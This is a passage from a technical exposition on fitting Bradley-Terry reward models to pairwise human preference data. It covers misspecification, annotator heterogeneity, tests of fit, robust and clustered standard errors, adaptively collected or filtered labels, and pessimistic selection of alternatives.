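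These preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, because the log-odds of the second policy against the first should equal the sum of the other two log-odds. But correcting the violation wouldn't fix the ranking. A majority prefers the second policy to the third, so any method that follows the majority in each pair will rank the second above the third. The ranking is wrong only as a ranking of average performance, and comparisons don't record how much better the winner was. Badithela and colleagues conclude that evaluators who can measure performance directly should average the measurements. They accept that the Bradley-Terry model is often the best option when nobody can measure the quantity of interest, and they consider it useful for judging language models' responses.

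### Annotators who disagree

Even if every annotator follows a linear Bradley-Terry model, the group may not. Suppose half the annotators give technical detail a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of −1, and a randomly chosen annotator judges each pair. The probability that one alternative is preferred to the other is then the average of the two groups' probabilities, and an average of logistic curves is generally not logistic.

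| Difference in detail | Pooled probability of choosing more detail | Pooled log-odds | Log-odds per unit of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.558 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.509 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If a single weight fit the pooled choices, the last column would be constant. For small differences, that column is close to 1, the average of the two groups' weights. For large differences, the two groups almost always choose opposite answers, so the pooled choices split almost evenly. With equal numbers of comparisons at differences of 1 and 2, the projected weight is 0.18. With this weight, the model predicts that people choose more detail more often when the difference is larger, but they actually choose it less often.

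The pooled fit can even contradict something on which all annotators agree. Suppose everyone also gives an illustration a weight of 0.1. In half of the comparisons, the first response has one more unit of detail. In the other half, it has two more units of detail and an illustration. The pooled log-odds are 0.45 and 0.26, so two weights can match both exactly:

- weight on detail: 0.45
- weight on an illustration: 0.26 − 2 × 0.45 ≈ −0.64

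The fitted model accounts for the flattening of the pooled curve by giving the illustration a negative weight. It predicts that people would choose the illustrated one of two otherwise identical responses 34% of the time, whereas every annotator would choose it 52.5% of the time. The model therefore contradicts a unanimous preference, which violates a basic requirement of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. Even unlimited answers to the same questions would only make the negative weight more certain. Asking about pairs that differ only in the illustration would expose the mistake.

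One remedy is to estimate separate weights for each annotator or group, which requires knowing who gave which answers. Pooled answers look the same whether the population is divided equally between weights of 3 and −3 or everybody is indifferent, because in both cases the population chooses each option half the time in every comparison. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone don't identify the distribution of preferences among annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

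Several answers from one identified person can supply similar information. In the divided population, a person who judges a pair with a difference of 1 twice gives the same answer 91% of the time, compared with 50% for someone indifferent. (Repeated answers from one person are also dependent, which causes separate problems for the error bounds.)

Fitting separate weights for each annotator takes far more data. At the earlier figure of about 400 comparisons per unknown, ten features require about 4,000 comparisons from every annotator. An analyst can reduce this by sorting annotators into a few groups, or by modelling each annotator's weights as the shared weights plus a personal deviation with a ridge penalty. The penalty pulls the weights of annotators who gave few answers towards the shared weights.

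The developer must then decide how to combine the weights. Averaging 3 and −1 gives 1, but this average treats a unit of reward as equally important for everyone. The first group's weight may be larger only because its annotators answered more carefully, as in the earlier example of careful and distracted annotators.

### Wins and majorities

When scores are free and people compare all pairs equally often, the projection works like a voting rule that ranks alternatives by their number of wins. To see why, suppose each alternative also has an imaginary, even contest against itself. At the maximum, each alternative's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With the imaginary contest included, the expected number is the same increasing function of the score for every alternative, so more wins mean a higher score.

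Ranking by average win rate, known as the *Borda count*, can disagree with majority choice. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order U, V, W, 40% rank them V, W, U, and all of them always answer according to their ranking. U beats each of the others with probability 0.6, for a total of 1.2 expected wins. V always beats W and beats U with probability 0.4, for a total of 1.4. The Bradley-Terry fit puts V first and predicts that it beats U with probability 0.58, although the true probability is 0.4.

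One can defend this result, because nobody ranks V last and 40% of annotators rank U last. But it depends on including W. If annotators compared only U and V, U would come first.

Badithela and colleagues report a reversal of this kind in data on real robots. When they ranked four policies with a variant of the model that also used partial task progress, PG-Diff came above π₀. After they added three other policies, the order reversed, although the data on PG-Diff and π₀ hadn't changed. Their own method, which ranks policies only once the evidence is strong enough, placed PG-Diff higher using all the available data. Sampling error may explain this reversal, whereas the one between U and V would persist with unlimited data.

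The issue also affects language models trained with DPO. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) cites work by Gölz and colleagues showing that DPO effectively acts as a Borda count when people's preferences differ, and that the result can serve those people much worse than the best available alternative.

### Tests of fit

When people judge the same pairs repeatedly, an analyst can compare the model's predictions with the observed frequencies. Suppose there are J distinct pairs, pair j has mⱼ comparisons and wⱼ wins for the first alternative, and the fitted probability is qⱼ. The Pearson statistic is

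X² = Σⱼ (wⱼ − mⱼqⱼ)² / ( mⱼqⱼ(1 − qⱼ) ).

If the model is correct and each pair has many answers, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with J − d degrees of freedom. The example with three lengths has two pairs and one weight, so it has one degree of freedom. If the comparisons are split evenly between the two pairs, about 37 in total are enough for an 80% chance of rejecting the linear model at the 5% level.

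The disagreement over technical detail is harder to detect because the true probabilities are closer to the fitted ones. For a difference of 1, the true probability is 0.611 and the fitted one is 0.546. For a difference of 2, they are 0.558 and 0.591. With comparisons divided equally between these two differences, the same power requires about 730 comparisons.

If J equals d, the model fits the observed frequencies perfectly and the test has no degrees of freedom, so no test could have revealed the error in the weight on illustrations. An optimal design with few distinct pairs, such as A–C and B–D in the running example, has this drawback.

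An analyst can also test for a particular failure by adding a feature to the model. If the extra feature has no effect, twice the increase in the maximised log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For the three lengths, the natural feature to add is the square of length. To test whether illustrations help correct responses but make erroneous ones worse, the analyst adds the product of the two features. This test also works when each pair was compared only once, as in most language model datasets, although the Pearson statistic no longer follows its usual distribution in that case. The number of features must still be small relative to the number of comparisons.

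A third test checks whether any set of scores could fit the preferences. The analyst estimates the log-odds for each pair in a triangle, adds them in order around the triangle, and tests whether the sum differs from zero by comparing it with its standard error. For the robot policies, where all three probabilities are 0.7, the sum is 0.85. With m comparisons per pair, its standard error is about 3.8/√m, so about 156 comparisons of each pair give 80% power. For the cycle among U, V and W, the sum is three times as large, so about 18 comparisons per pair give the same power.

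Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing whether winners and losers are independent given the prompt, for instance with Fisher's z-test or kernel-based methods. They caution that these tests may be difficult with high-dimensional data. A test may also reject independence only because of which pairs people compared, as the example with A, B and C showed. The test is more useful when the developer intended to generate winners and losers separately and wants to check that this worked.

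With enough data, all these tests will reject almost any model, because no real preferences are exactly linear and logistic. The size of the misfit therefore matters more than whether a test rejects the model. One useful measure is the difference between predicted and observed win rates within groups of similar comparisons. A difference of one percentage point may be harmless even if it is highly statistically significant with a million comparisons.

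### Robust standard errors

The usual confidence intervals rely on the Fisher information being both the curvature of the log-likelihood and the variance of its gradient. Under misspecification these are two different matrices. The *sandwich* estimator of the covariance keeps them apart:

A⁻¹BA⁻¹, where A = Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ and B = Σᵢ (yᵢ − qᵢ)² xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and qᵢ is the fitted probability for comparison i. The square roots of the diagonal entries are the *robust standard errors*.

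Suppose a feature differs by 1 in 90% of comparisons, and people answer with log-odds of 1. In the other 10% it differs by 4, and people find the responses so dissimilar that they choose at random. The projected weight is 0.37. With 1,000 comparisons, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.047, and the sandwich formula 0.060. The usual standard error is too small because the fitted model implies fairly predictable answers in the second group, where the answers are random.

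The sandwich formula slightly overestimates the standard error for a fixed design, because the expected value of (yᵢ − qᵢ)² includes the squared misfit (pᵢ − qᵢ)² as well as the noise in the answer. The misfit contributes to the variability of the estimate when the pairs are a random sample, since another sample would contain a different mix of pairs, but not when the list is fixed. The correct standard error for a fixed list in this example is about 0.052.

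Robust standard errors correct the width of a confidence interval but not its centre. In the example with three lengths and an even mix of pairs, the interval would cover a weight of 0 about as often as intended, but the fitted model would still never give medium the highest reward. The formula also assumes that the labels are independent.

### Richer models and other targets

If the reward is not linear in the existing features, adding features may solve the problem. With length and its square as features, the weights (2, −1) give the short, medium and long responses rewards of exactly 0, 1 and 0. Comparisons of medium with short and of long with medium, in any proportion, then determine both weights. But each new feature adds an unknown and can make separation more likely. No features of the individual responses can represent a cycle.

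If no reward function fits, the analyst can choose a target that doesn't depend on how often people happened to compare each pair. Frauen and colleagues define ranking scores directly as functions of the preference probabilities, averaged over prompts. They give three main examples:

- a projection that fits scores to the log-odds by least squares, with equal weight on every pair
- the average win rate, or Borda score
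- *rank centrality*, the long-run share of time that a rater would spend on each language model if they kept switching between models at random according to their preferences

The first set of scores equals the Bradley-Terry scores when that model holds. All three require every pair to have some chance of being labelled. Frauen and colleagues point out that, according to social choice theory, no ranking method is best by every criterion, so one must still judge which scores suit the purpose of the ranking.

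For a linear reward model, the analyst can similarly specify the mix of pairs that matters and multiply each comparison's term in the log-likelihood by that pair's desired share divided by its actual share. In the 75/25 design, reweighting to an even mix changes the projected weight from 0.47 to 0. Large multipliers make the estimate noisier, and reweighting cannot make up for kinds of pairs that people never compared.

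Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use scores. Munos and colleagues proposed it for non-transitive preferences, and Mohri and Zhong describe it, as do Raheja and Pochhi. It looks for a way of choosing responses, possibly at random, that no other way beats more than half the time. For the cycle in which U beats V, V beats W and W beats U, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. For the annotators who divide 60 to 40, it always selects U, while the Borda count selects V.

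### Whether a projection is good enough for ranking

Developers often need only the order of the responses, which a misspecified model can still get right. Suppose rewards are linear but the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities isn't logistic. If the difference vectors are normally distributed and people favour the better alternative more often than not, the projected weights θ† are still proportional to θ*. This is because a normal difference vector x is the sum of a part determined by ⟨θ*, x⟩ and an independent remainder with mean zero. The remainder drops out of the equation for θ†, which a suitable multiple of θ* then solves. Kadıoğlu and colleagues' estimator relies on normality for the same reason.

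Free scores have a similar guarantee when people compare all pairs equally often. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a higher-ranked alternative can't have fewer expected wins than a lower-ranked one, so it can't have a lower projected score.

This guarantee fails when the list of pairs is uneven. Suppose the true order of four alternatives is 1, 2, 3, 4, and people compare only three pairs. Alternative 1 beats 3 with probability 0.6, 3 beats 4 with probability 0.6, and 2 beats 4 with probability 0.9. These probabilities are consistent with strong stochastic transitivity. The fitted lead over alternative 4 is 0.81 for alternative 1 and 2.20 for alternative 2, which reverses the order of the top two. The model fits all three pairs perfectly, so the error cannot be detected from the data.

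A linear projection can also rank most of the compared pairs wrongly when a better weight exists. Suppose all comparisons have the same positive feature difference, but people choose the first response with probability 0.55 in 60% of them and 0.1 in the rest, for reasons the feature doesn't capture. The average probability is 0.37, so the projected weight is negative and predicts the less popular response in 60% of comparisons, while a positive weight would do so in only 40%. The negative weight still has lower logistic loss because choices are much more one-sided in the 40% of comparisons it ranks correctly.

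Mohri and Zhong prove a more general limit for families of reward functions in which every member gives nearly equal scores to the same pair of responses. For these families, no general rule guarantees that a small excess in logistic loss means a small ranking error. Linear rewards with bounded weights are such a family if two responses can have almost identical features.

The proof uses a single pair of responses. Suppose people always prefer the second response, but no permitted weights can make the two scores differ by more than 0.01. The lowest achievable loss is then 0.688, and setting all weights to zero gives a loss of 0.693, which is within 0.005 of the lowest. But zero weights give both responses the same score, so if ties go to the first response, every prediction is wrong.

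This result is a worst case for approximate minimisers. The exact minimiser in the example ranks the pair correctly, and confusing two nearly identical responses often does little harm. The example is also misspecified, because the permitted weights can't represent certainty about such similar responses. Mohri and Zhong show that requiring a minimum gap between the scores restores a guarantee, and they propose a smaller gap for responses with similar meanings. They report that a version of DPO with this change won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text. A fit with such a gap no longer estimates the log-odds of people's choices, so its scores are useful for ranking but not for predicting how often people will agree.

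## Labels that are dependent or selected

Suppose the preference model is exactly right, so that for every pair a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first alternative with probability σ(⟨θ*, x⟩). The estimate can still go wrong if labels depend on one another, if earlier answers determine which pairs are shown later, or if some answers are missing from the dataset.

The effect of dependent or selected labels on the estimate depends on the gradient of the log-likelihood at the true weights θ*, which is Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ. If each error εᵢ still has mean zero, the estimate stays centred on θ* in large samples and only its spread changes. If the errors don't average to zero, the estimate converges to different weights, and more data of the same kind only reduces its spread around those weights.

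### Many labels from one annotator

An annotator who minds factual errors less than most people do will surprise the model in the same direction in one comparison after another, so the errors on that annotator's labels are positively correlated. (If tastes differ widely, the pooled choices also stop being logistic, as the previous section explained.) Suppose an annotator judges the same kind of pair m times, each error has variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is

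mv [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

compared with mv for independent errors. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. With 100 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so 10,000 labels carry the information of about 1,680 independent ones. An analyst who ignores the correlation understates the standard error by a factor of 2.44, and a nominal 95% confidence interval then contains the true value only about 58% of the time.

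With the same correlation, recruiting more annotators helps far more than asking each of them for more labels:

| Annotators | Labels from each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,680 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,960 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Labels from 100 annotators carry no more information than 100/0.05 = 2,000 independent labels, no matter how many labels each annotator gives. The estimate is therefore consistent only if the number of annotators grows.

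Correlated errors do less damage when each annotator judges a variety of pairs. If everyone splits 100 labels equally between A–B and B–C, each weight depends on only 50 labels per person, and its design effect is 3.45. In the proof of the finite-sample bound, correlated errors multiply the limit on the expected value of G² by at most the design effect, and by the full design effect only if each annotator always judges the same difference vector.

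An annotator who favours the response on the left also makes correlated errors. If the collector randomises the order of the responses, x changes sign in about half of the comparisons, and these errors largely cancel in Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ. Randomising doesn't cancel the errors caused by unusual tastes, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both ε and x, leaving their product unchanged.

To get honest standard errors, an analyst can modify the sandwich formula from the previous section. Let qᵢ be the fitted probability for comparison i, and for each annotator g, add up the gradient terms before squaring them:

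s_g = Σ_(i in g) (yᵢ − qᵢ) xᵢ,  B = Σ_g s_g s_gᵀ.

This formula allows any correlation within an annotator's labels, but it needs many annotators. At the unpenalised MLE the vectors s_g sum to zero, so with 100 annotators B has rank at most 99. For a reward head with 4,096 weights, the formula would give zero uncertainty in at least 3,997 directions.

### Rankings split into pairs

The pairs that developers get by splitting a ranking of K responses are also dependent. If all rewards are equal, someone who places a above b also places a above c with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 if the two answers were independent.

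Fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood to these pairs still gives a consistent estimate under the Plackett-Luce model. In this model, the annotator picks a response as best with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, then picks from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. When the annotator first picks one of any two given responses, the odds between the two are e raised to the difference in their rewards, whatever other responses remain. Each pair taken alone therefore follows the Bradley-Terry model, and every error has mean zero.

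The alternative is to maximise the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove a worse finite-sample bound for this estimator than for the split pairs, with an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root. They suspect that this factor comes from a loose analysis, because the full-likelihood estimator is the better one in large samples. Both estimators are then approximately normal around θ*, but the covariance of the full-likelihood estimator is the inverse Fisher information, while the split estimator has a sandwich covariance that is generally larger.

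The difference is easy to calculate if all rewards are equal. The table shows how many independent comparisons one ranking is worth, with pairs drawn at random from the same K responses.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Value when split | Value with the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.83 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Splitting thus raises the variance by about 6% for four responses and 14% for nine. Zhu and colleagues compared the two estimators in a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9, using 10 to 500 samples and drawing the features and true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution. Both estimators' errors fell with more samples, and the full likelihood had the smaller error, by a wider margin for K = 9.

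Treating the split pairs as independent is a more serious mistake than splitting them. When all K responses have equal rewards, the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times what the usual formula gives, so for nine responses a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 72% of the time. The grouped sandwich formula above corrects the variance if each ranking is its own group.

The split estimator also needs a weaker assumption than the full likelihood. Suppose annotators rank from the bottom up, at each step removing a response with probability proportional to e raised to minus its reward. Every pair still follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the split estimator converges to θ*. But the rankings no longer follow the Plackett-Luce model, so the full-likelihood estimator converges to a different value. For example, if one of three responses has a reward of 0.69 and the other two have 0, the full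 likelihood estimates this difference as about 0.66. Both the bias and the gain in precision from using the full likelihood are small here.

### Pairs chosen from earlier answers

Adaptive collection is meant to gather the most informative labels. Liu and colleagues describe rules that choose the comparison whose reward difference is most uncertain under the current model, or whose answer is hardest to predict. They also describe a method that chooses the annotator and the comparison together. Such rules use a model fitted to earlier answers, so the choice of pairs depends on the earlier labels.

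The likelihood keeps its form. The probability of the whole dataset is a product over comparisons,

Πₜ P(xₜ | earlier pairs and answers) × P(yₜ | xₜ),

and if the rule for choosing pairs uses only recorded answers and chance, the first factor doesn't involve θ. The analyst can therefore maximise the same function ℓ as before. This would fail if the collector also used unrecorded information about the coming answer, such as an annotator's remark about the responses.

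The earlier proof of the error bound no longer works, because it requires every error to have mean zero given the complete list of pairs. The error εₜ still has mean zero given everything that happened before comparison t, including the choice of xₜ. Errors with this weaker property are called *martingale differences*.

Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*, build bounds from this property. Imagine a forecaster who assigns probabilities to each answer before seeing it. After n comparisons, let Rₙ be the probability that the forecaster gave to the observed answers, divided by their probability under θ*. Let f be the forecaster's probability that the first alternative wins the next comparison, and p the true one. The expected factor by which R changes is then

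p × f/p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)/(1 − p) = 1,

however the collector chose the pair. R is therefore a non-negative martingale that starts at 1, and Ville's inequality says that it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the log-likelihood of the true weights never falls more than log(1/δ) below the forecaster's. The weights that meet this condition form a *confidence sequence*, a series of confidence sets that all contain θ* at once with the stated probability.

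The calculation is short for a single weight. Suppose the forecaster predicts each comparison of B with C using Laplace's rule, which gives B a probability of (wins + 1)/(comparisons + 2), counting only earlier comparisons of the two. If B wins three of ten, the probabilities the forecaster gave to the observed answers multiply to 1/1,320. For δ = 0.05, the confidence set contains every θ₁ under which the answers have at least a twentieth of that probability, so it runs from −3.27 to 1.01. The ordinary interval runs from −2.20 to 0.51. The wider interval remains valid if the collector decides after each answer whether to ask about B and C again.

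With d weights, the sets are only as narrow as the forecaster is good. In the linear model with normal noise, Clerico and colleagues give the optimal width, measured in log-likelihood, as of order

d log n + log(1/δ),

whereas a fixed design needs only d + log(1/δ). For 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, log n is 11.5, so the guaranteed error would be about 3.4 times as large if the constants were equal. Part of that price buys validity at every sample size. Zhu and colleagues also note that their bound for data collected in advance has better logarithmic factors than similar bounds for interactive learning.

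### Repeated looks and uneven attention

Ordinary confidence intervals are guaranteed to have their stated coverage only at one sample size chosen in advance. If there is no real effect and a collector tests all the data so far at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%, rising to about 25% with twenty batches.

In *Efficient computation of mixture confidence sequences in generalized linear models*, Di Caterina, Pace and colleagues (2026) simulated recomputing 90% intervals for a logistic regression coefficient as batches of 2, 20 or 100 observations arrived. They repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The share of runs in which the ordinary interval had missed the true value at least once rose rapidly towards 100%. With confidence sequences, the share stayed below the intended 10%, although a version tuned on a preliminary batch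 slightly exceeded it in some larger models. The observations were independent, so the experiment measures the effect of repeated looks separately from that of choosing pairs adaptively.

One of their sequences replaces the usual multiplier of the standard error with a larger one. For a 95% sequence with a standard normal weighting and an estimate near zero, the multiplier is 3.26 when the standard error is 0.1 and 3.90 when it is 0.01, instead of 1.96. An analyst can compute the sequence from ordinary regression output, but it relies on the same normal approximation as the usual interval, so it is no more reliable near separation.

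Adaptive choice can also bias an estimate when the total number of comparisons is fixed. Suppose a and b have equal rewards, and a collector with 20 questions asks the first ten about this pair. If a leads, the collector asks the other ten about a different pair, and otherwise asks them about a and b again. Later answers therefore dilute an unlucky start for a but not a lucky one, so a's average share of wins is 0.531 instead of 0.5. With a hundred times as many questions, the bias shrinks to about 0.003, but the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the bias never becomes negligible relative to it.

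Consistency needs slightly more information when the choice of comparisons depends on earlier answers than when the design is fixed. For linear regression with a fixed design and independent errors, *Strong consistency of least squares estimates in multiple regression* (Lai, Robbins and Wei, 1978) needed only minimal assumptions about the design. *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models* (Lai and Wei, 1982) allowed each regressor to depend on earlier outcomes, and proved convergence when the smallest eigenvalue of nΣ_D grows without limit and faster than the logarithm of the largest. Few collectors would violate this condition by accident, since the logarithm of a million is only 13.8, but a rule that stops collecting a kind of comparison after a few discouraging answers would violate it.

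*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for estimating free scores when the choice of pairs depends on earlier answers. The Bayesian estimate converges to the true scores if every pair's long-run share of the comparisons stays above some positive number. The normal approximation also requires the average Fisher information per comparison to converge to a fixed limit with no untested direction. A collector can satisfy the first condition by choosing a small fraction of the pairs at random, but must check the second for each selection rule because the remaining choices may keep shifting between pairs.

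In their simulations of ranking tasks, choosing the pair with the least predictable answer worked best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, choosing pairs to spread the estimated scores apart, relative to their uncertainty, produced better rankings. They also cite Bramley's warning that adaptive pairing in educational assessment artificially inflates the standard reliability score. A high reliability score from an adaptive study is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a fixed list of pairs.

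### Selection on the answers

The estimator remains consistent when some comparisons are left out, as long as the choice of which to leave out doesn't depend on the answers and the remaining pairs still cover every direction in feature space. For ranking language models, Frauen and colleagues assume a version of the first condition, in which whether a pair is labeled is independent of what its label would be, given the prompt.

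Now suppose the decision does depend on the answer. Let k₁ be the probability of keeping a comparison if the first alternative wins, and k₂ the probability if the second wins. Among the comparisons that remain, the log-odds are

⟨θ*, x⟩ + log(k₁/k₂).

If k₁ = k₂, the extra term is zero, even when both probabilities vary from pair to pair. Otherwise, selection shifts the estimate. For example, if a platform keeps every comparison that the longer response wins but loses half of those that the shorter one wins, the extra term is log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of the longer response in every pair.

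Filtering by agreement is a special case. Suppose a developer asks two independent annotators about each pair and keeps the pair, with its agreed label, only if they choose the same response. When the first annotator picks the first alternative, the second agrees with probability p = σ(⟨θ*, x⟩), and otherwise with probability 1 − p. The extra term is then log[p/(1 − p)], which equals ⟨θ*, x⟩, so the log-odds double:

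p² / [p² + (1 − p)²] = σ(2⟨θ*, x⟩).

The filtered data follow the linear Bradley-Terry model exactly, but with weights 2θ*, so no test of fit can detect the change. In the running example, the estimate converges to (−2, 0.2) instead of (−1, 0.1). If the developer requires k annotators to agree, the estimate converges to kθ*.

The fitted model ranks the alternatives correctly but gets the scale wrong. It predicts that a person would choose B over C with probability 0.119, when the true probability is 0.269. The scale also matters when a developer trains a language model against the reward. As Liu and colleagues explain, the usual objective subtracts a penalty of τ times the divergence from a reference model, and its solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(reward/τ). Doubling the rewards therefore has the same effect as halving τ. With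 τ = 1, if one response's true reward is 1 unit higher than another's, training on the doubled rewards multiplies its odds relative to the other by 7.4 instead of 2.7.

A developer who knows about the doubling can correct for it by halving the weights. The filter then loses little information about close pairs, since a pair of labels that disagree shows only that the rewards may be similar. It loses almost nothing for A against B, but for B against C the filtered data contain about 35% less information than the original two labels per pair. Keeping all the labels avoids this loss and makes the correction unnecessary.

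The ranking stays the same only if the developer filters every kind of pair in the same way and both judges have the same weights. Suppose an error lowers the reward by 0.15 and an illustration raises it by 0.1, so that C is better than A. If the developer filters only the comparisons that test illustrations, the weight on illustrations doubles to 0.2 and A ranks above C.

If the second judge follows a Bradley-Terry model with different weights θ′, the same derivation gives θ* + θ′. For example, if that judge ignores errors and gives illustrations a weight of 1, the weights change from (−1, 0.1) to (−1, 1.1), which again moves A above C. Filtering with an existing linear reward model that always picks its higher-scoring response is worse, because every label that passes the filter favors the response that model scores higher. The data are therefore separable, and no finite MLE exists, however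 large the dataset.

Keeping only strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did for its tests, has an effect between no filter and an agreement filter. Suppose a person forms an impression of the reward difference with logistic noise, and calls one response "much better" only if the impression exceeds a threshold c in size. If the true difference is Δ, the log-odds among these strong answers are

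log[ (1 + e^(c + Δ)) / (1 + e^(c − Δ)) ].

For Δ = 1 this is 1.43 with a threshold of 1 and 1.74 with a threshold of 2, and it approaches 2 as the threshold rises. Larger differences increase by a smaller percentage. With a threshold of 1, a difference of 1 increases by 43%, while a difference of 3 increases by 30%, to 3.89. So this filter exaggerates the rewards and also makes the linear logistic model slightly wrong. The same formula applies if people skip a question or declare a tie whenever their impression is weaker than c.

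### When annotators see different pairs

Selection can also affect who answers which question. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) studies cases where the options people see depend on their preferences. In its toy example, cat people and dog people tend to see different menus, both offering a cat and a dog but only one offering a fish. The shares choosing cats and dogs differ between the menus, so an analyst might conclude that adding the fish causes the difference, although it affects nobody's choice.

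Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. Suppose all annotators give an error a weight of −1, but half give an illustration a weight of 1 and the other half give it −0.8. The average weights are (−1, 0.1), as in the running example. Suppose also that the annotators who like illustrations ask questions that call for diagrams, so they compare A with B, while the others compare B with C. The estimate then converges to (−1, 1), which are the weights of only the annotators who like illustrations, and it gives A and C equal rewards. If the collector had assigned the pairs at random, the log-odds of preferring A to B would have been 0.08, close to the average illustration weight of 0.1.

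The fitted model matches both pairs exactly, so a test of fit would not detect a problem. In other cases a test would reject the model for a misleading reason. The 2021 paper shows that a mixture of people with ordinary, consistent preferences can produce any system of choice probabilities if the options offered depend on the chooser. A cycle in pooled comparisons may therefore come from three groups who each judged a different pair, even if no individual has cyclic preferences.

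The paper finds evidence of such confounding in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Each person chose among the modes of transport available to them, and people who like driving are presumably more likely to have access to a car. Language model feedback has a similar structure when users write their own prompts, because the prompt determines which responses they compare.

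Assigning pairs to annotators at random removes the problem. If that isn't possible, the analyst can reweight the comparisons as in the previous section, but based on how likely each kind of annotator was to see each pair. In the example, however, the people who dislike illustrations never judged one, so no weighting can recover their answers.

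## Alternatives the comparisons do not cover

People usually estimate rewards in order to choose something, such as the response to show a user. The data semi-norm averages an estimate's errors over the compared pairs, but a choice depends on the error in the estimated difference between the chosen alternative and the best one. Picking the highest estimate also favours alternatives whose rewards the analyst has overestimated. Suppose one alternative has a true reward of 1, estimated with a standard error of 0.05, and ten others have a true reward of 0, each estimated with an independent standard error of 1. At least one of the ten gets an estimate above 1 about 82% of the time, and the analyst then picks a worse alternative.

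### Measuring coverage

*Coverage* describes how well the comparisons test the feature direction u that a decision depends on, for instance the difference between the feature vectors of two candidates. We measure it by the length of u through the inverse of Σ_D:

‖u‖_(Σ_D⁻¹) = √(uᵀΣ_D⁻¹u).

The comparisons cover u well when this length is short. As shown earlier, if the semi-norm error is at most R, the error in the reward difference along u is at most R times this length. The length is infinite if u lies outside the span of the difference vectors.

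When rewards are nearly equal, a dataset of n comparisons estimates the reward difference along u about as precisely as n/‖u‖² direct comparisons of two alternatives that differ by u, where ‖u‖ is this length. In the earlier lopsided design, people compare A with B 9,999 times and B with C once. D's lead over C has a length of about 1, so the dataset estimates it as precisely as almost 10,000 direct comparisons of D with C would. D's lead over B has a length of about 100, which makes the dataset only as precise as about one direct comparison of D with B.

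### A choice that depends on one answer

Zhu and colleagues use this design in Theorem 3.9 to show that a *greedy* choice, which takes the alternative with the highest estimated reward, can fail however many answers people give. As before, the analyst maximises the likelihood over weights of limited length. The estimated rewards of A, B, C and D are θ̂₁ + θ̂₂, θ̂₁, 0 and θ̂₂.

With probability 0.269, B wins its only comparison with C, and θ̂₁ is then positive, as shown earlier. A then has a higher estimated reward than D, and B a higher one than C, and the greedy choice is A if θ̂₂ is positive and B if it is negative. The true rewards are −0.9 for A, −1 for B and 0.1 for D, so the greedy choice is worse than D by at least 1.0.

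If C wins instead, the greedy choice is D or C, which costs at most 0.1. Let q be the probability that θ̂₂ is negative. The expected shortfall from the best alternative is then

0.269 + 0.1q.

More comparisons of A with B reduce q, but the expected shortfall never falls below 0.269, even though the semi-norm error goes to zero. (The theorem itself states a shortfall of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Its printed proof includes a step that needs more than 500 comparisons, which the two-feature version avoids.)

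This result is compatible with the consistency of the MLE because the design changes with n. The share of comparisons between B and C is 1/n, so the information about θ₁ never grows. If that share were fixed, the MLE would be consistent. With a share of 1%, for example, the first 500 comparisons include five between B and C, and B wins most of those five with probability 0.124. After 2,500 comparisons, the probability that B leads is 0.007.

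An analyst has one finite dataset, and some of its directions may resemble the B–C comparison even if their shares of the comparisons would stay the same in a larger dataset. For example, a feature that differs in one pair out of 5,000 will differ in about two comparisons in a dataset of 10,000. The greedy choice relies on those two answers whenever a candidate has the feature.

### Pessimistic choice

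A *pessimistic choice* takes the alternative with the best lower confidence bound. The analyst first picks a reference vector v, such as the features of a familiar alternative, and gives each alternative the score

L(a) = ⟨θ̂, φ(a) − v⟩ − R‖φ(a) − v‖_(Σ_D⁻¹).

The first term is a's estimated lead over the reference, and the second is the largest error in that lead that the confidence set allows. In the example with ten poorly estimated alternatives, subtracting two standard errors from each estimate reduces the chance of picking one of those ten from 82% to about 2%.

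Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the loss from this rule. For a single prompt, let a* be the best alternative and â the pessimistic choice. If the confidence set contains θ*, then

true lead of â ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*) ≥ true lead of a* − 2R‖φ(a*) − v‖_(Σ_D⁻¹).

The first inequality holds because L never exceeds the true lead, and the second because â has the highest L. In the last inequality, the estimate of a*'s lead may be too low by as much as R times the length, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again, so the shortfall is at most 2R‖φ(a*) − v‖_(Σ_D⁻¹).

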